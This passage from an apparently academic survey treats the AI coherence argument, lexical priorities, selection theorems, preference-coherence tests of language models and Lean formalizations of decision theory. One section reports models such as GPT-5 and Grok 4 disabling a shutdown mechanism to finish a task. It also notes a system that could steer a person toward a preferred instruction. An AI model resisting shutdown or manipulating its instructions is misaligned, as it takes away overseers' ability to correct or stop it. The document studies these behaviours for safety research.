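When the options form a continuum, an agent that gives survival a large finite value can choose differently from one that gives it lexical priority. Suppose a courier can add √r to its earnings by accepting any probability r of a fatal crash. If it values survival at some large number M and maximizes M(1−r) + √r, it chooses r = 1/(4M²), which is tiny but not zero. A courier that gives survival lexical priority chooses r = 0.

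The lower levels matter only when the levels above them tie exactly, and exact ties are rare. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries fill a triangle, while those that tie with a given lottery at the top level lie along a line. Two lotteries picked at random will therefore almost never tie. Nearly everything the candy agent does, even walking to the shop, will slightly change its chance of survival. If its rough estimates suggest a tie, it has reason to refine them before it thinks about candy. So a careful lexical agent would almost always behave like an expected utility maximizer that cares only about the top level.

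This is close enough to expected utility maximization to support the forecast about AI. Omohundro's reasons for expecting a maximizer to acquire resources apply at least as strongly to an agent with a ranked list of utilities, which will give up everything lower on the list for a slightly better chance at what is at the top. A weaker premise 1 that allowed such lists would still support most of what its proponents want.

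Lower levels have more influence if a designer makes ties common. In one of Shakerinava and colleagues' examples, an agent plans four steps ahead on a small map where some states carry a 10 per cent risk. From one state it gives up a high reward to take a safer route. From another, both routes are exactly equally safe because the map specifies the risks, so the agent takes the one with more reward.

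Without such a map, a designer might tell the agent to ignore small differences in safety, but this can create a cycle. Suppose the agent ignores differences of up to 0.6 percentage points and then compares rewards:

| Option | Chance of safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 99.0% | 3 |
| Y | 99.5% | 2 |
| Z | 100% | 1 |

It prefers X to Y and Y to Z for the reward, but Z to X for safety. The Upfront Money Pump exploits cyclic preferences like these. Rounding each chance to the nearest percentage point before comparing would prevent the cycle, but would violate independence, because mixing in a third lottery can shrink the difference between two chances until rounding removes it.

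### Giving shutdown instructions lexical priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that some safety requirements call for infinite differences in utility. It cites an experiment in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

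The paper treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI system learns a person's preferences and acts on them. If the person's preferences about shutdown are independent of those about the task, the system's utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. The paper uses this to show that the system can't be both useful and willing to shut down unless the value of shutting down depends on what the person has asked for. Even then, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a finite penalty for disobeying. The paper proposes giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can justify evading it. The same approach could put system prompts above users' requests.

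If no task is worth more than 100, a finite utility of 101 for obeying is enough to rule out options that are sure to involve disobeying. Infinite utilities are needed if the value of tasks has no upper limit, or if the designer wants to rule out even the smallest avoidable risk of disobeying.

Ruling out every such risk has drawbacks. If the top level is the probability of obeying whatever instruction the person gives, the system will give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability slightly. It may also prefer one instruction to another. If it were slightly more likely to succeed at shutting down than at staying on, it would have reason to get the person to tell it to shut down, but a system that solves the shutdown problem must not try to do this. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using lexicographic goals to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running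 software safely. They recommend such goals only where no trade-off is acceptable, and think such cases may be less common in practice.

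## Does training or competition select for expected utility maximizers?

A money-pump argument starts with an agent's preferences and describes a situation in which acting on them leaves the agent worse off. Selection theorems instead start with a process that rewards performance, such as training, natural selection or a market, and derive what the survivors must be like. This approach suits forecasts about AI because developers keep the systems that do well and retrain or discard the rest. Selection can also remove flaws that the agent can't detect or doesn't want to fix.

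In 2021, Wentworth proposed a programme of proving such theorems to find out which kinds of internal structure, such as goals or a model of the world, selection favours across a broad range of environments. He also wanted the results to be informative about real systems. Whatever a rock does, its behaviour maximizes some utility function, so a useful theorem should show in what sense a bacterium resembles an expected utility maximizer and a rock doesn't.

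### Repeated bets

Betting provides a case simple enough to solve completely. Suppose many bettors start with $1 each and bet on the same coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In each round they stake some fraction f of their money on heads at even odds. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, about 60 per cent of the tosses are heads, so the logarithm of a bettor's wealth changes per round by about

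g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2.

| Share staked each round | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 50% | $0.03 | about $13,800 |
| 100% | $0 | about $83 million |

The last column shows why expected wealth is a poor guide to who survives. A bettor who stakes everything has money left after 100 rounds only if every toss lands heads, and the chance of that is about one in 15 billion trillion.

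By the law of large numbers, a bettor who always stakes 20 per cent will, with probability 1, eventually overtake and stay ahead of anyone who always stakes some other fraction. After 1,000 rounds with 600 heads, the first bettor has about 163 times as much money as one who stakes 10 per cent. This strategy, called the Kelly criterion, maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so in this environment competition does select for behaviour that fits expected utility theory.

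But it selects for one particular utility function. The bettor who stakes everything also maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to money. That bettor satisfies all four axioms and can't be money-pumped, yet will almost certainly go broke. The favoured utility function also depends on the environment. If a group pooled its money each round and spread it over a thousand independent coins, staking everything would make the pool grow by nearly 20 per cent a round, and a group that staked only a fifth would fall far behind.

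The result also shows little about how the winner makes decisions. A program with no beliefs or utilities that always bets a fifth of its wealth does as well on this coin as one that calculates the expected logarithm of its wealth. And since only wealth counts, preferences that don't affect wealth can have any structure, including gaps and cycles.

How strongly competition selects against exploitable preferences depends on how often exploiters appear, so even a costly flaw may survive if it is rarely exploited. A bettor who loses one cent to a money pump only once keeps the same long-run growth rate. But if exploiters take 0.1 per cent of the bettor's wealth in every round, after 5,000 rounds the bettor will have less than 1 per cent as much as an otherwise identical rival.

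### What a capable agent must know

Recent selection theorems concern knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. They assume that the agent's utility function is known and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The agent must cope with a wide range of changes to that environment. Each change either fixes or shifts some variable in a way that does not depend on the others, or is a random mixture of such changes.

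Their first theorem is that the agent's optimal decisions under all these changes determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. The proof uses the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose a street vendor earns 1 by stocking umbrellas in rain or ice cream in sun, and nothing otherwise. A change to the environment makes the weather sunny with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If the usual chance of rain is r, the best choice switches from umbrellas to ice cream when (1 − q)r = 1/2. So if a vendor who always chooses optimally switches at q = 1/3, an observer can work out that r = 3/4.

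Their second theorem covers agents that are slightly worse than optimal. The recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall in expected utility, as long as that shortfall is small. The third theorem is a converse, showing that a good enough causal model is sufficient for finding nearly optimal policies.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions to choose from, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent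 could have. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If one of its actions has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a certain state, an observer can estimate that probability to within 10 percentage points.

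The proof gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot has to press one of two buttons and then try a sticky door ten times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds only if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses the right button, only if the door opens more than k times. If an optimal robot presses the right button when k is 6 or less and the left button when k is 7 or more, the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time.

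A second theorem shows that the result requires foresight. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its behaviour puts no useful limit on the error in any transition probability.

The demanding assumption that the agent is competent at every goal may be stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

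In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version for average performance, which also covers agents that choose at random, and presents it as a selection theorem in Wentworth's sense. Each test goal works like a bet. If the right side of a bet succeeds with probability 0.8 and the wrong side with probability 0.2, an agent whose success rate is within 7.5 per cent of the best possible can pick the wrong side at most 10 per cent of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, though, an agent can pick the wrong side every time and still be within 4 per cent of the best.

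Nayebi extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment. To do well, such an agent needs a memory that distinguishes histories that call for clearly different bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also addresses this case. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. Similarly, if training never includes anything like a money pump, it should not directly select against preferences that a money pump could exploit.

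### Why this is not a result about preferences

Each of these theorems takes the goals or the utility function as given. A robot that fetches tea or coffee equally well on request must know its way around the building, but it needn't prefer either drink. It could have a preferential gap between them, or cyclic preferences among ten drinks, and still satisfy every assumption of the 2025 theorem.

An optimal agent in that theorem maximizes its chance of achieving the goal it is given, which is the same as maximizing expected utility if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. But the theorem assumes this competence and derives the world model from it, so the theorem isn't evidence that selection produces expected utility maximizers.

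Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who knew only the policy would need the goal to infer the world model, or the world model to infer the goal.

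They also contrast their theorem with Savage's, which derives both beliefs and utilities but assumes that the agent satisfies his axioms. They point out that one could assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, although it need not have learned anything about its environment. Their theorem concerns the real environment and assumes no rationality axioms. It shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. That is a fairly weak sense of "world model", a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls surprisingly ambiguous.

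### Testing answers by computation

Since these theorems leave preferences open, researchers have to measure them. Andrews proposes several tests that need only an agent's own answers.

His search for the worst Dutch book is a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity (here the bookmaker's guaranteed profit) subject to linear constraints. Suppose a language model gives rain a probability of 0.7, wind 0.6, and both together 0.2. Any two of these answers are consistent, but all three are not, because the first two require rain and wind to coincide at least 30 per cent of the time. A bookmaker can sell the model $1 tickets on rain and on wind for a total of $1.30, and buy a $1 ticket on both from it for 20 cents. The model has paid a net $1.10 for a position that is worth at most $1 whatever the weather. The bookmaker gains at least 10 cents on total stakes of $3, or 3.3 cents per dollar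 staked, and no other set of bets guarantees a higher rate.

If the model had assigned 0.3 to rain and wind together, there would be no Dutch book, because its answers would fit probabilities of 0.3 for both, 0.4 for rain alone, 0.3 for wind alone and 0 for neither. The computation produces either a set of losing bets or a set of probabilities, and anyone can check the result by hand.

For choices, Andrews uses Afriat's theorem. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on drinks. When tea costs $1 and coffee $2, it buys five coffees. When the prices are reversed, it buys five teas. Both times it could have bought the other bundle for $5, so no utility function on which more is better can explain both purchases. These choices score 0.5 on a common index of consistency that runs from 0 to 1. The conflict disappears only if the tester ignores every alternative that costs half the budget or more.

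A further test covers beliefs and utilities together. The model divides a budget among assets that each pay out in only one state of the world, and another linear program checks whether a single probability function and a single utility function with diminishing returns fit all its choices. Andrews found no one who had run this test on a language model.

Passing any of these tests shows only that a finite set of answers fits the theory. Andrews points out that such data cannot test continuity.

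Scores also depend on how hard the test is. Andrews cites a 2023 finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on the consistency index, higher than human subjects, but their tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same index to 160 moral choices, and GPT-4o scored 0.333. To interpret the scores, the paper compared each model with 1,000 sets of random choices from the same options. GPT-4o was not clearly better than chance, but seven other models were, including a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that scored 0.417.

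Andrews also cites some evidence of selection. Chandak and colleagues trained a language model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, without rewarding consistency, and its forecasts of related events became harder to exploit. This makes sense because the facts are consistent, so a forecaster that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. It is less clear that training would make preferences consistent, since they have no shared set of facts to match.

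### Does coherence rise with capability?

The main evidence that training or competition selects for expected utility maximizers comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some noise.

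The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

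Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is easy, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They checked these seven-step ladders with another language model, kept 100, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over a given alternative.

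On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. When asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they had mostly understood the ladders. Results for one family of models show no steady rise with size:

| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | Sequences passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
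| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning.

A single small dip is enough for a model to fail a sequence on this test, but it passes a sequence if it always picks the ladder outcome or never does. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but it also had the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable upward trend. Some of its passes may therefore reflect indifference to the changes, or alternatives so good or bad that the changes didn't affect its choices. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

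The two papers measure different things, so both may be right. Larger models have fewer preference cycles among fixed outcomes, but there is no good evidence that they respond more consistently when an outcome gets better or worse.

Reasoning before answering helps more reliably. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that they complied more often when they reasoned first. Ajayi and colleagues found the same for most models, though reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

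Some of the tests by Tak and colleagues reveal less than others about a model's preferences. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points, and checked that the model switched only once. To test independence, they checked whether adding the same third lottery to both options reversed a preference. In both tests, they told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model can follow that instruction just by calculating averages correctly, so these results measure its arithmetic more than its preferences.

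### Did anyone test completeness?

The experiments mostly imposed completeness. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have preferential gaps, but the models they tested could only answer "A" or "B". They used a proxy for completeness, which was how confidently a model chose the same option across repetitions and changes of order. Larger models were more decisive. But a model with a gap between two outcomes still has to pick one. If its picks vary, the fitted utilities treat the outcomes as nearly equal, and if it habitually picks the same one, it appears to have a firm preference.

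*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a still weaker measure, the probability that a model answers with one of the offered options. A model that chose at random between A and B would get a perfect score.

Forced choice can also make gaps look like incoherence, because someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves this for people who compare a language model's answers to provide training data. The same could be true of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested. An agent with a gap between a ladder outcome and an alternative may pick the ladder outcome, then pick the alternative after the ladder outcome has improved slightly, and so fail the test without having inconsistent preferences.

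Tak and colleagues came closest to testing completeness. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and allowed the answer "Indifferent". But they counted answers such as "incomparable" as violations, and did not check whether "Indifferent" meant that the options were equally good. In one example, Qwen3-8B was given a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Its reasoning made the choice depend on an unknown interest rate, left the matter unsettled, and ended with "Indifferent". That answer could just as well reflect a gap in the model's preferences as indifference between the options. In another example, the same model's reasoning cited doubt about whether an AI can prefer $30 to $20 at all as a reason to answer "Indifferent".

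A better test would let the model say it has no preference, then make one option slightly worse and ask again, to distinguish a gap in its preferences from indifference. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders already contain suitable pairs, so the main change would be to stop forcing a choice.

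## Which of these results have been machine-checked?

Proof assistants have checked the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and close relatives of the Dutch book theorem. None of the formal proofs described below covers a money-pump argument, Petersen's theorems or the complete class theorem, but a simple case of the complete class theorem follows quickly from a lemma checked in Lean.

### Two versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

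Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used Isabelle to prove that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean 4 version that also covers the uniqueness of the utility function. Both assume a finite, non-empty set of outcomes, so neither applies to lotteries over every possible sum of money. Both also take completeness and transitivity as axioms. Their other definitions differ:

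| | Parsert and Kaliszyk (Isabelle) | Li (Lean 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | A probability distribution from Isabelle's own library, restricted to the chosen outcomes | A function that gives each outcome a non-negative real number, with the numbers adding up to 1 |
| Independence, for 0 < p ≤ 1 | X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z | If X ≻ Y, the mixture with X is strictly better; if X ~ Y, the mixtures are equally good |
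| Continuity | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, some p from 0 to 1 gives pX + (1−p)Z ~ Y | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z and X ≻ Z, some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 give pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |

With finitely many outcomes, the two definitions of a lottery amount to the same thing. Given completeness, so do the two independence axioms.

Under the Isabelle axiom, mixing in a third lottery can neither remove a weak preference nor create one. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, mixing can't remove a weak preference but can create one, so that version allows the traveller who wants only some chance of Cardiff, whom the Isabelle axiom rules out.

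Both versions of independence also cover indifference, which the strict form of the axiom leaves out. The indifference case can be derived from the strict form using continuity, but anyone combining a money pump for the strict form with one of these theorems would have to add that derivation to the formal proof.

Much of the Isabelle proof doesn't need the number of outcomes to be finite. Parsert's *Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, the file that contains the definitions, first shows that raising the chance of the better of two lotteries is always an improvement, however many outcomes there are. It then assumes finitely many outcomes to find a best one and a worst one.

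Li's continuity axiom contains a mistake, at least as the paper prints it, both in words and in Lean code. It should apply only when Y is strictly between X and Z, but it also applies when Y is X itself:

1. Suppose the agent prefers X to Z, and let Y be X.
2. Continuity then requires some mixture pX + (1−p)Z, with p strictly between 0 and 1, to be better than X.
3. But by independence, X is better than every such mixture, because each one replaces part of X with something worse.

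An agent that satisfies the printed axioms therefore can't prefer anything to anything else. The theorem is still true because a constant utility function represents total indifference, so a proof assistant would accept a correct proof of it. Requiring X ≻ Y ≻ Z would fix the axiom.

### Hypotheses and axioms

Lean has a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, but it would not reveal this mistake. In decision theory, continuity is an axiom. In Lean, it is a hypothesis of the theorem, part of the "if" clause. The command reports something else, the general principles that a proof uses without proving them. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, normally relies on three:

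- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any non-empty collection.
- When a relation sorts objects into groups, related objects belong to the same group, and Lean can treat each group as a single object.

A report that lists only these three passes the check. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) notes that the check also rules out unfinished proofs, because Lean's placeholder for a missing proof would appear in the list.

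A theorem can have a clean axiom report and still assume a lot. For example, the statement "if premise 1 of the coherence argument is true, then premise 1 is true" has a one-step proof that uses no axioms, so its report is clean. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* therefore separates the question of which foundational axioms a proof uses from the question of where it relies on an unproved outside assumption.

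Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, provide a larger example. They study preferences between options with several attributes, and ask when a sum can represent them:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

Expected utility has this form. If the attributes are an act's outcomes in each state, each term is the state's probability times the utility of the outcome in that state.

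A theorem by the decision theorist Peter Wakker gives conditions under which such a sum exists. Li and colleagues' Lean version has a clean axiom report, but it assumes the hardest part of Wakker's construction as a named hypothesis. They also treat a theorem stating that preferences satisfy certain conditions if and only if an average of utilities represents those preferences. They prove that the representation implies the conditions, but assume the converse as a hypothesis called AverageUtilityHardDirection. As they explain, a theorem with a clean report can still rest on assumptions, which are visible in its statement.

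Their full code also declares two assumptions about topology as Lean axioms. These would appear in the report of any theorem that used them, but the theorems they audited use neither.

### What the 2026 counter-models show

Li and colleagues trace the missing part of Wakker's theorem to a cancellation condition, which requires trade-offs to add up. Suppose a tenant is indifferent between two rooms with a 40-minute commute and three rooms with a 60-minute commute, and also between three rooms with a 20-minute commute and four with a 40-minute commute. The condition then requires the tenant to be indifferent between two rooms with a 20-minute commute and four with a 60-minute commute.

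Li and colleagues state that this condition does not follow from four others:

- *Weak order.* Preferences are complete and transitive.
- *Restricted solvability.* If one value of an attribute makes an option too good and another makes it too bad, some value makes it exactly as good as the alternative.
- *The Archimedean condition.* No difference in value is infinitely larger than another.
- *Tradeoff consistency.* How two differences within an attribute compare doesn't depend on what the agent uses to measure them.

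Li and colleagues' main evidence is a counter-model that ranks pairs of real numbers by their sum. It satisfies all four conditions, but it also satisfies the cancellation condition, contrary to their abstract. They prove in the same paper that any preferences represented by a sum satisfy that condition.

They do prove a result about this model that concerns one part of Wakker's construction. The construction measures an attribute by marking off steps of equal value, like the marks on a ruler. In the counter-model, the marks are evenly spaced numbers such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, with gaps between them, so the four conditions don't guarantee marks arbitrarily close to every value.

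A separate counter-model, with three attributes, violates the cancellation condition but satisfies single-coordinate independence, which means roughly that how the agent ranks the values of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. So Lean has certified that cancellation doesn't follow from single-coordinate independence. The two models together don't establish the stronger claim about the list of four. Li and colleagues mention that formalizing Wakker's full construction would supply the missing input, and they expect that work to take months.

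Lean did catch an error in their own work. An early version of their argument that the representation is unique used an assumption that is false even for simple sums.

### Arbitrage and Dutch books

*The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho 2026) proves several versions of the no-arbitrage theorem. The version closest to the Dutch book theorem has one period, finitely many states and finitely many assets. Here, arbitrage is impossible if and only if some probabilities, positive in every state, make every asset's price fair. If the assets are bets at an agent's own prices, this is the stronger form of the Dutch book theorem, which also excludes bets that can lose but never win. The theorem assumes that the agent will buy or sell each bet at a single price.

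Coelho also proves versions of the theorem for one asset over several periods with finitely many states, and for several assets over one period with any number of states. For several periods and any number of states, he reduces the theorem to a statement about single periods, which he assumes without proof.

*Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) reports another Lean proof of the one-period theorem for any finite number of states and assets. The book also describes a procedure that finds either the probabilities or a portfolio that exploits the prices. The Lean proof does not verify this procedure, because it uses a general separation theorem from Mathlib instead.

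Coelho's finite proofs also use separation. The central lemma concerns a closed convex cone, here a closed set of lists of numbers that contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. If no list in the cone has non-negative entries adding up to 1, then there is one set of strictly positive weights that gives every list in the cone a weighted sum of zero or less. In a market, each list contains a portfolio's gain in each state.

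The same lemma gives the complete class theorem for finitely many states, when the available policies are all the random mixtures of a finite list:

1. Let v contain an undominated policy's average payoffs in the different states, and let w₁ to wₙ contain those of the policies on the list.
2. Consider every sum c₁(w₁ − v) + … + cₙ(wₙ − v) with non-negative c's. These sums form a cone, which is closed because it comes from finitely many lists.
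3. If the cone contained a list with non-negative entries adding up to 1, mixing the policies in proportion to the c's would dominate v. So it contains none.
4. The lemma then supplies positive weights under which no wᵢ has a higher weighted sum than v. Scaled to add up to 1, they are probabilities for which the undominated policy maximizes expected payoff.

*Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) gives an Isabelle proof of a related result for markets where people post separate buying and selling prices. In Doty's example, A and B are claims about two share indices, and every bet pays $1 if it wins. A trader can buy a bet on A for 40 cents and one on B for 50 cents. Other people will pay the trader 30 cents for a bet on "A and B" and 70 cents for a bet on "A or B". The trader takes in $1.00 and spends 90 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens,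 so the trader is sure to make 10 cents.

Doty proves that every guaranteed profit corresponds to an inequality that holds for all probability functions. In the example, the inequality comes from the rule that the probabilities of A and B have the same sum as the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B". He also shows that finding the profit is equivalent to the logic problem of working out how many statements on a list can be true at once. The list in the example is "not A", "not B", "A and B" and "A or B", and exactly two are true in every case. Nobody in this market has to name one price for both buying and selling. But the theorem is about trading strategies, and Doty doesn't present it as a rule for what anyone should believe.

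These results do not yet cover money pumps. Coelho's multi-period markets come closest, because a strategy specifies what to hold at each date, given what has happened so far. But the trader has no preferences that could lead it to abandon the strategy halfway through. A formal money-pump argument would need an agent that predicts what it will prefer at later choices, or one that remembers what it has turned down.

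### Accounting for assumptions

Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem states that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal. According to Fortune (2026), the Harvard economist Scott Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times when a verification system built by the company Axiom Math flagged an assumption in it that Aumann had stated but never proved. When Kominers asked colleagues about the assumption, they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it.

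The Lean study that followed calls this kind of work "assumption accounting". The study's code, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, contains the inputs and outputs of the company's AI prover for two theorems, so readers can compare them. It also contains a version of Aumann's theorem that people tidied up by hand.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that anyone had learned much. In the comments on his blog post, *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson), he pointed out that people had known for half a century, without Lean, that the theorem requires both people to start with the same probabilities. His objection is fair for assumptions that everyone already states, but formalization is more useful when people have overlooked an assumption or kept one out of habit. For example, Omohundro's attempt to derive the expected utility axioms skipped completeness, and a formal proof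 would have failed until someone added it as a hypothesis.

Machine-checking can also show that an assumption is unnecessary. *From Swap Axioms to Weighted Geometric Means* (2026) classifies automated market makers, programs that exchange one asset for another according to a formula. An earlier version of the project included an axiom about path independence, but the Lean proof showed that the main result didn't need it.

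A formal theorem sometimes includes a hypothesis that seems to be missing from the original paper. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for economics and computation, repeatedly ran into this problem. The hypothesis might be stated elsewhere in the original paper, it might follow from the paper's model, or it might make the formal result weaker than the original. The project's rule is to search the original paper first and derive whatever its model already implies.

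*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) grades each formal result by how faithfully it represents the intended mathematics. Of 804 entries, 766 are full proofs, 18 restate results from other libraries, and 20 prove less than the result they are named after. The automatic checks missed a theorem about option prices whose hypothesis could never be true. A review for faithfulness found the error, and the library now also proves that the revised hypothesis is true under ordinary conditions.

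The same precaution would have caught the mistake in Li's continuity axiom. Besides proving the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one can use Lean to check an example of an agent that satisfies all the axioms and prefers one outcome to another. No such example exists under the axioms as printed.

### AI provers

By late 2026, AI systems could find and formalize proofs far harder than any in the coherence debate. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's long AI-generated argument that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI released the argument with a Lean version that a computer can check.

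Ilin's paper, most of which AI wrote, describes an archive of formal mathematics that AI agents maintain. The archive contains 211 finished projects and more than three million lines of Lean, including the Navier–Stokes work. AI wrote the proofs in 102 of the projects, people wrote them in 70, and the rest are mixed. Every project must use only the three standard axioms. Each also needs a separate review of whether its formal statements match the claimed results, and these reviews have found mismatches.

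For the Navier–Stokes result, reviewing the formal statement is far easier than reading the proof. The archive's project on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations contains 48,626 definitions, theorems and other declarations, but a reader who trusts Lean has to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. Mathematicians also agree on what the equations are and what it means for a solution to blow up.

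Premise 1 of the coherence argument has no agreed formal statement for an AI system to prove or refute. For the completeness axiom, the premise's truth depends on whether "liable to pursue dominated strategies" means that an agent's preferences allow a loss or force one.

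## How would the money-pump dispute be stated for a proof assistant?

Before a proof assistant can check premise 1 of the coherence argument, someone has to define preferences, decision trees, ways of choosing and losses. The definitions are short, but several of them settle questions the two sides disagree about.

### Preferences, trees and choice rules

Let Ω be the type of outcomes (roughly, the set of them), and let `R x y` mean that the agent finds x at least as preferable as y. In the style of Lean:

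```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
def Better (x y : Ω) := R x y ∧ ¬ R y x
def Tied   (x y : Ω) := R x y ∧ R y x
def Gap    (x y : Ω) := ¬ R x y ∧ ¬ R y x
```

Nothing here requires either `R x y` or `R y x` to hold, so the definitions allow preferential gaps. Without chance events, a decision tree is either a final outcome or a choice between two smaller trees:

```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
inductive Tree (Ω : Type)
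  | done   : Ω → Tree Ω
  | choice : Tree Ω → Tree Ω → Tree Ω
```

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent can keep A or go on to choose between B and A⁻. As a tree, this is `choice (done A) (choice (done B) (done A'))`, where `A'` stands for A⁻. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses a more general definition of a decision tree with eight components, which Petersen adapted from Hammond. It adds chance events and records which states of the world are still possible at each point.

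*Money-Pump Arguments* defines a plan as a specification of what to choose at every choice point that the agent can reach while following it. A plan is a path to one final outcome unless there are chance events, in which case it must cover every way they might turn out and leads to a lottery. Gustafsson calls a plan available if the agent can intentionally follow it, and he stipulates that every plan in his trees is available. A formal definition that counts every path as an available plan includes the same assumption.

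A choice rule determines which branches the agent may take, and it can depend on what the agent has already turned down:

```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
def Rule (Ω : Type) := Set Ω → Tree Ω → Tree Ω → Prop
-- c past t s: having turned down `past`, an agent at t may move to s
def Forgetful (c : Rule Ω) := ∀ past past' t s, c past t s ↔ c past' t s
```

Every rule must allow at least one branch at each choice. A rule is forgetful if it does not depend on the past, as decision-tree separability requires. Thornley's policy is not forgetful, because it depends on which options the agent has already turned down.

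Finally, let `Ends c t x` mean that an agent following rule c could finish tree t with x, and let `results t` be the set of all final outcomes in t. Premise 1 can then refer to either of two kinds of loss:

```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
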